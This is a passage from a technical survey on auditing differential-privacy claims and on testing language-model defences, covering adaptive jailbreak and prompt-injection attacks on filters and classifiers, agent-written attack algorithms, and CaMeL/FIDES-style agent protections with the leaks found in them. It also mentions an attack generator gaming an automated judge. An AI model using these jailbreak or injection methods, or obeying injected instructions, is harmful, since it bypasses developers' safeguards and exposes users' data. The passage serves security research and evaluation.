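Suppose a company claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ. If an attack answers "in" 1% of the time when a person's record is absent, it can answer "in" at most 2.7% of the time when the record is present. If an auditor measures 10% instead of 2.7%, e^ε must be at least 10, so ε is at least 2.3 and the claim is false, unless the result was due to chance.

To rule out luck, the auditor trains many models with the record and many without it. Say there are 1,000 of each, with 100 true positives and 10 false positives. A standard calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced each count. With 95% confidence, the TPR here is at least 8.2% and the FPR at most 1.83%. Even these values give ε ≥ ln(8.2/1.83), or about 1.5, so the claim is still false. With only 100 models of each kind, 10 true positives and one false positive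 would give the same measured rates. But the lower limit on the TPR would be 4.9% and the upper limit on the FPR 5.4%, so the audit could not show that the claim is false.

### A claim of 0.21

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, applied this test to backpropagation clipping, a new variant of DP-SGD with public code. Its designers reported a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and was (0.21, 10^-5)-differentially private, which beat the previous state of the art by a factor of 30. At ε = 0.21, an attack's TPR can be at most 1.23 times its FPR, plus δ. The audit had four steps:

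1. The auditors took 25 images that were not in the training data and gave each a wrong label, so that it would leave a stronger trace. They trained 1,000 models with each image, plus 1,000 without any of them, and kept the image that was easiest to detect.
2. They trained another 2,000 models, half of them with this image, to decide when the attack should answer "in". They settled on a loss below 2.64, where the loss measures how far the model is from giving the image its (wrong) label.
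3. They discarded all these models and trained 100,000 new ones with the image and 100,000 without it.
4. They ran the attack on the new models and counted its answers.

The attack output "in" for 174 of the models trained without the image and 4,922 of those trained with it. With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 true positives. After allowing for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues put the false positive rate below 0.274% and the true positive rate above 4.491%. This gives ε > 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value, with less than one chance in ten billion of error. They trained so many models partly to get a nicer graph, since about 1,000, or eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

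The attack treated the training code as a black box, so it showed that something was wrong without identifying the mistake. The auditors then found it by reading the code. The program averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's influence by 4,096, and then clipped the result. But it calculated the noise as if clipping had come before averaging, so it divided by 4,096 again and added 4,096 times too little noise. The designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate.

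The proof was about an algorithm with the right amount of noise, so the audit did not refute it. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

### Checking the program from inside

Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, and many privacy bugs are simpler than the statistics needed to detect them from outside the program. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs less computation, for auditors who have the source code. The tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and forces those steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything else should then be identical, because only the noisy steps are supposed to depend on private data. The tool also checks that the inputs to each noisy step differ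 by no more than the program declares.

Researchers used a testing tool on 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. A function in Microsoft and Harvard's SmartNoise limited extreme values in a copy of the data, but then computed its result from the original. One setting in Synthcity reduced the noise to zero. MOSTLY AI's software applied two noisy steps to the same column but counted the privacy loss from only one. The tool found no violations in several other libraries, including OpenDP and TensorFlow Privacy, although bugs may still appear with untested datasets.

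### Noise that a computer cannot produce

A program can also add the right amount of noise and still leak private data. The proofs assume noise on a continuous scale, but computers round numbers, which breaks the assumption, as it does for robustness certificates. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2012) showed that the usual way of generating Laplace noise, which is often used to protect statistics, leaves gaps between the values it can produce.

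Gaps in the values a noise generator can produce can break the guarantee. As a simplified example, suppose the generator produces only multiples of 0.3, and the true answer to a query is either 0 or 1. If the published result is 0.6, the answer must be 0, because no multiple of 0.3 added to 1 gives 0.6. An attack that outputs "0" only for such results has a false positive rate of zero. If its true positive rate is above δ, no finite ε satisfies the inequality.

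The gaps are in the last digits of the result, so neither a graph of the noise nor an audit that only checked whether results were above or below some threshold would have revealed them. Mironov found that all four general-purpose systems then available to the public were vulnerable, and that a few queries were enough to breach their guarantees. In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues later extended the attack to Gaussian noise, including the noise used in training neural networks.

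One remedy is to use noise that takes only whole-number values, which a computer can generate exactly. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* introduced a way to do this with Gaussian noise. De Medeiros and colleagues then built SampCert, a set of noise generators with more than 12,000 lines of machine-checked proof in Lean. The proofs show that the generators produce exactly the intended distributions, and that adding this noise gives the intended privacy. Amazon uses SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms, a service for analysing sensitive data. According to slides from Lean, SampCert's trusted base (the parts assumed to be correct without proof) includes the tool that extracts the running code from the proofs, but not Lean's compiler.

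SampCert removes the flaw that Mironov exploited, but a program that samples noise from the correct distribution can still leak information through side channels. Jin and colleagues showed that the time a program takes to generate whole-number noise can reveal how large the noise is. An attacker who knows the size of the noise can narrow down the true answer.

### From thousands of training runs to one

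Nobody can train a large language model a thousand times to audit it. Steinke and colleagues therefore found a way to audit a model with a single training run:

1. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. The auditor trains one model and gives each canary a score for how strongly the model seems to have been affected by it.
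3. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and may skip the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a canary is in the data are even. If δ is negligible, the finished model can shift these odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1. The guesses are not independent, because they all concern the same model, but Steinke and colleagues prove that a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than if they were. An auditor who gets 755 of 1,000 guesses right can therefore reject a claim of ε = 1 with 95% confidence.

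They tested the method on a network that classifies small images, with an auditor who could see the weights after every training step. The proven limit was ε = 4, and the audit showed that ε was at least 1.8.

Later work raised such bounds in several ways. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a better attack and improves the bound by up to three times. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the algorithm's privacy with a curve of error rates instead of one pair of ε and δ, and reports bounds that match the true value. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that turning scores into yes-or-no guesses throws away information, so they add up the scores instead. The normalised sum approximately follows a bell curve, which lets them calculate a tighter bound.

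*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes the need for the extra run. Auditors can therefore test a model that already exists, but they no longer decide by coin flip which records go into training. If the records left out are newer than those included, for example, an attack may detect their age instead of their membership. Auditors have to correct for such differences or find comparable records that were not used in training.

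### The best of many thresholds

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) examines a statistical flaw in many published audits. An attack needs a threshold, such as the loss of 2.64 used above. Auditors often try many thresholds on the same models and report the one that gives the highest bound. Each bound on its own has at most a 5% chance of being too high, but the highest of many is more likely to be too high by chance.

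To measure the effect, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits of an algorithm whose true privacy they knew, using the best possible attack. The reported bound was too high in up to 19.4% of audits instead of 5%. Larger samples made the problem worse. Few people had noticed because the bounds in real audits were usually so far below the proven limits that even an inflated one didn't look wrong. Some of the original papers did acknowledge the issue.

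They then repeated several audits of real models with valid statistics. Among these were a many-run audit by Milad Nasr and colleagues, one by Meenatchi Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro in which the auditor sees only the final model, and a one-run method by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues:

| Audit | Proven ε | Measured bound, uncorrected | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr, many runs | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
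| Nasr, many runs | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, many runs | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Steinke, one run | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 |
| Mahloujifar, one run | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

Across all the audits that used the flawed method, the valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. Some of this drop is overcorrection, because the valid methods gave a false alarm in fewer than 0.5% of simulated audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. Better statistical methods could probably recover part of the difference.

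The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of models and calculate the bound on another. Tramèr and colleagues did this, so their result remains valid. Auditors can also use all the models for both steps and require a higher confidence level for each threshold they try. They must choose the remedy before seeing the scores, because picking the one that gives the higher bound would recreate the problem.

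### What a low bound leaves open

Most audits end with a measured bound below the proven ε. This does not confirm the proof, because a better attack might have succeeded and the true ε could still be above the proven limit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if testing their chosen image had not refuted the claim, the model might still have leaked a different image.

A low bound also doesn't show that the proof is loose, meaning that the algorithm is more private than the proof can establish. The auditor may simply have made too few guesses. *UniAud* (2025) notes that the number of observations limits the bound even if every guess is right. With 100 correct guesses out of 100, a one-run audit can show only that ε is at least 3.5, at 95% confidence. To show that ε is at least 8, the auditor would need about 9,000 guesses, all of them correct.

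The audit's method of analysis can also cause a gap between its estimate and the proven ε. When an algorithm only adds Gaussian noise to a number, mathematicians can calculate its ε exactly, so a loose proof can't explain the gap. Yet *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports that the 2023 one-run method's estimate falls short of the true value even in this case, however carefully the auditor tunes the method. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that earlier experiments by Steinke and colleagues had already suggested that a gap would remain even with more data.

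The bound an audit reaches also depends on the strength of the attack. In one of the audits that Dorseuil and colleagues repeated, the auditor saw only the finished model, and the best valid bound was 1.10 against a proven 8. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's auditor also saw only the finished model, but could choose the worst possible starting weights, and reached 8.06 against a proven 10. The two audits used different networks and images, so the comparison isn't clean, but the second result makes it hard to take the first as evidence of a loose proof. A bound close to the proven ε, like 8.06, shows that the proof is nearly tight if it is correct, but not that it is correct.

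A low bound is therefore informative only if the audit could have detected a violation. Suppose a model's makers claim an ε of 4, but a bug makes the true value 8. If the proven values in the table are close to the true ones, the 2023 one-run audit would typically measure about 3.1 and miss the bug. Mahloujifar's method would measure about 4.4 on average and would usually catch it, though by a small margin.

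## Why are defences for language models tested with adaptive attacks?

A privacy auditor can compare a measured bound with a proven limit, but most defences for language models have no such limit. Their designers add instructions, training or filters and then attack the result, so the whole case for the defence depends on how good the attack was. The same was true of ciphers before security proofs.

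These defences are meant to stop two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developers want it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's request.

It is hard to prove a theorem about either because nobody has an exact rule for when the attacker has won, such as a rule for deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Robustness certificates avoid such questions by relying on distance, but distance is a poor guide to meaning in text. A paraphrase can change every word of a request without changing its meaning, and deleting "not" can reverse the meaning. Developers therefore rely on red teaming, in which people or programs pose as attackers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box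 LLMs* calls it "the de facto measure of safeguard efficacy".

### The average and the worst case

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 known attack prompts and a defence blocks 990 of them, for an average failure rate of 1%. An attacker who knows which ten prompts get through will use only those and succeed every time. An attacker who knows how the defence works can also write prompts that are not in the benchmark.

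A benchmark reports the average success rate of a fixed list of attack methods against a defence, but users need to know the highest success rate of any method an attacker could find. The result of testing any one method is a lower bound on this worst case. If testers measure a success rate of 70%, the worst case is at least about 70%. They learn nothing new about the worst case from a result of 0%, because a success rate can't be below 0%.

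Testers need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, to get a useful lower bound on how often attacks can succeed. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a defence that filters a model's inputs and outputs. A standard attack succeeded 0% of the time, but one adapted to the defence's layers succeeded 71% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous if attackers can try many times. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the defence would have to limit the success rate per attempt to about one in 100,000.

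Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always refuses a certain prompt, repeating that prompt a thousand times doesn't help, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can have a better than 63% chance of succeeding. With prompt injection, an attacker can also make many attempts at once by emailing the same text to a thousand people whose assistants read their mail.

### What happened to image defences

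Researchers learned the value of adaptive attacks from image classifiers. The usual search for adversarial examples follows the gradient, the effect of each small pixel change on the network's error. Some defences made the gradient useless. For example, if a program first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them by calculating the gradient as though the rounding step were absent.

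In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this and similar adaptations to break published defences that had seemed robust only because they hid the gradient. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another group of defences. The designers had already tested these with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak or targeted the wrong part of the defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that designers of language-model defences have forgotten these lessons. Many test only against a fixed list of old attack prompts. Others run a general-purpose attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence, which Nasr and colleagues consider worse than how image defences were tested a decade earlier.

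### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences. Most of the designers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. All the new attacks repeat one loop: propose some attack texts, score them, keep the best, and use those to propose better ones. There were four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient method calculates which changes to the text bring the model closest to the output the attacker wants. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence, because such methods are still unreliable for text.
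- A reinforcement-learning method trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work.
- A search method asks a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Seven of the defences protect an existing model against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested these on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for assistants that handle things like messages and calendars. The "fixed attack" below is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo:

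| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
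| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. All eight set-ups would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of such attacks.

The other five defences did no better. The designers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, reported that attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds specially optimised text to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which rely on training. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a second model from a simple task. The attack passed this check and made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

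The title of the paper introducing MELON calls it a "provable defense". MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same actions both times, injected text probably caused them. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. An attacker with the paper and the code used injections designed to make the assistant behave differently in the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time. MELON relied on attackers not knowing the dummy request, which goes against Kerckhoffs's principle.

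Of the defences in the table, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with this filter, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's apparent robustness may come from blocking harmless text.

The human contestants beat every challenge, even some where the success rate of submissions rounds to 0.0%. Against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 170 independent attempts. The contestants and the search method both attacked 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The contestants together broke all 29, while the search method broke 69%. This comparison favours the contestants because the search method ran only once on each combination.

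Nasr and colleagues advise designers to try to break their own defences by hand, since they know best where the weaknesses are, and to make it easy for others to try. Human testers should have full details of the defence. Withstanding automated attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and designers should not tune a defence to pass them. People should also check the attacks that automated judges count as successful, because the judges make mistakes. In one case, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned high scores by repeating the words it was meant to make the model say. Nasr and colleagues write that even a good evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

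### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Adapting an attack to each defence takes skilled work, but AI agents can now do some of it. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote algorithms that search for attack texts, rather than writing the texts themselves. They then tested these algorithms and used the results to write better ones.

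One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 19 of the 40 past the filter, and the agent's best got 32. The agent's algorithm was the best of up to 100 versions on those same 40 requests, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. The result is still valid evidence against the filter, because the 32 requests did get through.

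In another experiment, the agents developed attack algorithms by trying to make three small models output random strings. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, which the agents had never seen. The best ones succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. The attacker only had to make the model output one particular word, so these figures are not comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured.

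Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning old ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only one published algorithm. The older attacks could therefore have been much stronger, and robustness scores based on untuned versions are probably too high. Scores can also change a lot with the set-up. In an earlier version of *Claudini*, published algorithms succeeded at most 10% of the time against the same OpenAI filter, while the agent's succeeded up to 40% of the time.

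Panfilov and colleagues propose that surviving such agents should be the minimum requirement for any claim of robustness. Their algorithms need access to the target's internal calculations, so they cannot attack a model offered only as an online service, but developers can run them on their own models.

### Safeguards in deployed systems

Large AI companies now protect their models with several layers of defence, and some of these have held up well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the defence that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity as it answers, and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier that uses more compute. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial, so its robustness did not come from blocking everything.

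Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They found one attack that Cunningham and colleagues class as high-risk, meaning it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that draws answers to all eight.

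All the researchers work at Anthropic, and the numbers are too small to show that the new system is better than the old one. The previous generation had 13 high-risk failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Paid red-teamers made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside that programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

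In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack on earlier defences of this kind. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, Anthropic's classifiers had failed completely only once in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. The only feedback the attack uses is whether the classifier blocked each query. It found a universal jailbreak after 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. Combined with better prompting, this jailbreak produced answers that contained on average 68% of the technical details the graders were looking for. Against the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5, the average was about 76%, after 800,000 queries that cost $210. Both companies have since added countermeasures. The results for Anthropic's newer system come from human red-teamers, so they are weak evidence of how it would fare against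 an attack like this.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) found large differences between companies in how much it costs to jailbreak their models. FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran several hundred thousand automatically generated attacks against four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and less than $300 was enough to jailbreak Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It warns that this result is "not a certificate of safety", because it tested only certain known kinds of attack and an expert would probably find more.

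### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues test defences to learn whether they work at all, which is their answer to the common objection from defenders that test attackers have more access or larger budgets than real ones. They add that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented processors is nowhere near as secure as a cipher. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, or about 2^19, whereas searching for an AES-128 key takes 2^128 trials. Many attacks need far fewer queries. When the search method succeeded on AgentDojo, it typically took 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Attackers may not need access to the target while developing an attack, since McKenzie and colleagues succeeded 33% of the time without it.

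The objection is stronger for online services that monitor their users. UK AISI acknowledges that its attack took months to develop and used accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account that triggered the filter so often would probably lose access, so UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Nobody can ban users of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. *Security Stress Test* points out that developers also can't patch copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies keeps working indefinitely.

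Defenders also argue that an imperfect defence is worth having if it increases the effort an attack takes, and there is good evidence that some defences do. UK AISI found that, for certain harmful requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gives an example in which the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. But the institute had broken every leading model it had tested by May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

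Making an attack take more time and money deters some attackers more than others. Seven hours of expert work will deter most casual users, but only one person has to do it if the resulting jailbreak works on many requests and that person publishes it. Attackers can also switch to a less well defended model. Someone who wants help that both Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 can give has little reason to spend $14,000 jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 when $58 is enough to jailbreak Grok 4.5.

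## What can be proved about an AI agent?

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will ignore an instruction hidden in an email. But an agent also contains ordinary software, which passes data to the model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as sending a message or paying a bill. Engineers can prove, for example, that this software will never send a private file to a stranger, even when an attacker controls what the model writes.

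Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request, emails and web pages as one stream of text. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no reliable way to make a model obey one part of that text and only read the rest. The defences in this section therefore separate the user's request from the other text outside the model.

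### A plan that the attacker cannot change

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one such defence, CaMeL, in 2025. To explain it, Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document, and sends it.
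2. An interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the notes, it tags them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. This model has no tools. The planning model never sees its answers, which inherit the tags of the notes.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, it may send a document only to an address that the user trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

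If an attacker has edited the notes, the injected text may take over the quarantined model, but it can't delete the user's files, because no step of the program deletes anything. It can still replace Bob's address with the attacker's, but CaMeL's policy check then stops the program from sending the document there. An earlier design, described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), had the two models but not the tags, so it would have sent the document to the attacker.

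The intended guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, is that the agent's actions always follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, and that every action obeys the policies. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a branch. The argument does not assume that the quarantined model resists attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), which uses a similar split for browsing, assumes the attacker can choose any answer of the permitted type.

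CaMeL's designers argue for this guarantee from the design but have not proved it as a theorem. The guarantee can also restrict an attacker very little if the plan is too broad. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off and told it to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, with a branch for every tool. An attacker who controlled the file could then use any of the tools without departing from the plan.

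### The cost in completed tasks

With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed, but it finished only 37.5% of ordinary banking tasks, compared with 67% to 71% with them off, depending on the model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both sets of figures come from designers of competing systems, and the first covers only 16 different tasks.

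Many of the failures result from the policies themselves. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in an untrusted file, and the policy forbids payments based on such files, the agent has to refuse.

### Microsoft's alternative

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which also labels data, but its planning model chooses one action at a time. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

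Two rules cover most cases. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. The agent may send information only to people allowed to read it.

In the example with Bob, FIDES would store the untrusted notes in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. If it has to read the notes to decide what to do next, it may open the variable, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. A compromise is to have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the notes. The attacker then controls only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on the answer.

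Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data directly to places where an attacker can read it. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions, or from timing and message sizes. For example, if an agent emails an accountant only when a balance is high, anyone who sees the email being sent learns something about the balance.

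These are the percentages of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed without an attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with the policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The undefended agent let 152 injections through, and FIDES let 21 through with its policies off. With the policies on, Costa and colleagues count none, after excluding three that the benchmark scored as successes. This result is weaker than it appears, because they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company that deploys FIDES has to work out for itself which data an attacker could reach.

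The table may also overstate how much the protection reduces task completion. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that real agents usually ask for human approval before consequential actions. Benchmarks let the undefended agent act without asking, but score the protected one as failing whenever it would need to ask. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how often each agent has to ask a person. By giving the planning model information about the policies, they reduced these requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

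### Attacks that stay within the plan

An attacker can do harm without changing the plan. A malicious email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent will deliver as instructed. In another case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill as written in a file, and an attacker replaced the bill with a false one. This attack succeeded twice against the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the only successes in 1,296 attacked runs. They report that four independently built systems all had trouble with such cases, where the content is false but the data flows as the user requested.

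The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover everything that might appear there. They averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an advertisement could still send the agent to a malicious site by imitating a cookie notice, because the plan already included clicking the notice. A policy can hardly prevent this, because the same click may close a notice or delete an account.

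*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that a policy can also permit several data transfers that together add up to one nobody meant to allow. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, note that CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so its policies can't easily require the agent to resolve or escalate every security incident before finishing. Their tool checks such rules against the whole plan before the agent starts.

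Willison worries most about the user, who has to maintain the policies and answer the requests for approval. People who see too many requests start to approve everything. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of requests by letting a user endorse an email once, instead of approving each of ten actions based on it. However, one careless endorsement then permits all ten actions.

### Holes in the enforcement

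The enforcing software is part of the trusted base, and audits in 2026 found faults in it. Garby and colleagues read CaMeL's interpreter and discovered that inserting untrusted text into a longer string made it trusted. They also found a subtler leak. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if a secret balance is above some threshold, because the decision depends on the secret. But a program can make the same decision in two stages:

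1. It sets two variables, *low* and *rich*, to true. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets *low* to false.
2. If *low* is still true, it sets *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is still true, it sends the email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 2. CaMeL tags only variables that the program actually changes, so *rich* remains public although its value now reveals the secret, and the email goes out. An attacker can't insert this program, because the planning model writes it without access to untrusted data, so the leak is more a gap in the guarantee than a ready-made attack.

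CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter's tracking, can also leak secrets. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret. Information-flow systems usually tolerate a one-bit leak, but the loop can repeat the test on other bits until it reveals the whole secret.

A system of protected agents can also be insecure even when the guarantee holds for each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no data policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as harmless data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats requests as coming from its user. The notification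 agent therefore wrote a new plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, although each agent had followed its own plan.

The usual tests would barely have revealed this flaw. On a benchmark extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and only 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. Passing untrusted data between agents through a separate channel fixed the flaw and reduced the rate to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

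A defence that copies another system's design may not match its results either. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence based on Microsoft's FIDES, not FIDES itself, using one model and one set of policies. For three of the attackers' goals, between 11% and 23% of attacks still succeeded.

Garby and colleagues responded to the faults they found by proving their own interpreter correct in Lean. They proved, roughly, that secret inputs can affect the distribution of public results only through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in their language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. Their agent completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL without policies. To do this, it may declare some untrusted data trustworthy in its plan, and both successful attacks exploited such a declaration.

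### Certificates for prompts

Other researchers have tried to certify how a model or filter responds to altered prompts, as robustness certificates do for altered images. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which defends against attackers who add a string of tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful request. It removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt. If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt whenever the filter would flag the original request alone.

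This proof needs no assumption about how the attacker chose the tokens, but it depends on where they are. Covering 20 tokens at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens through a prompt, bringing its length to 50 tokens, there are more than 47 trillion versions to check. Erasing tokens also cannot undo a paraphrase. The method can reject harmless prompts too. For example, removing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a question that the filter should flag.

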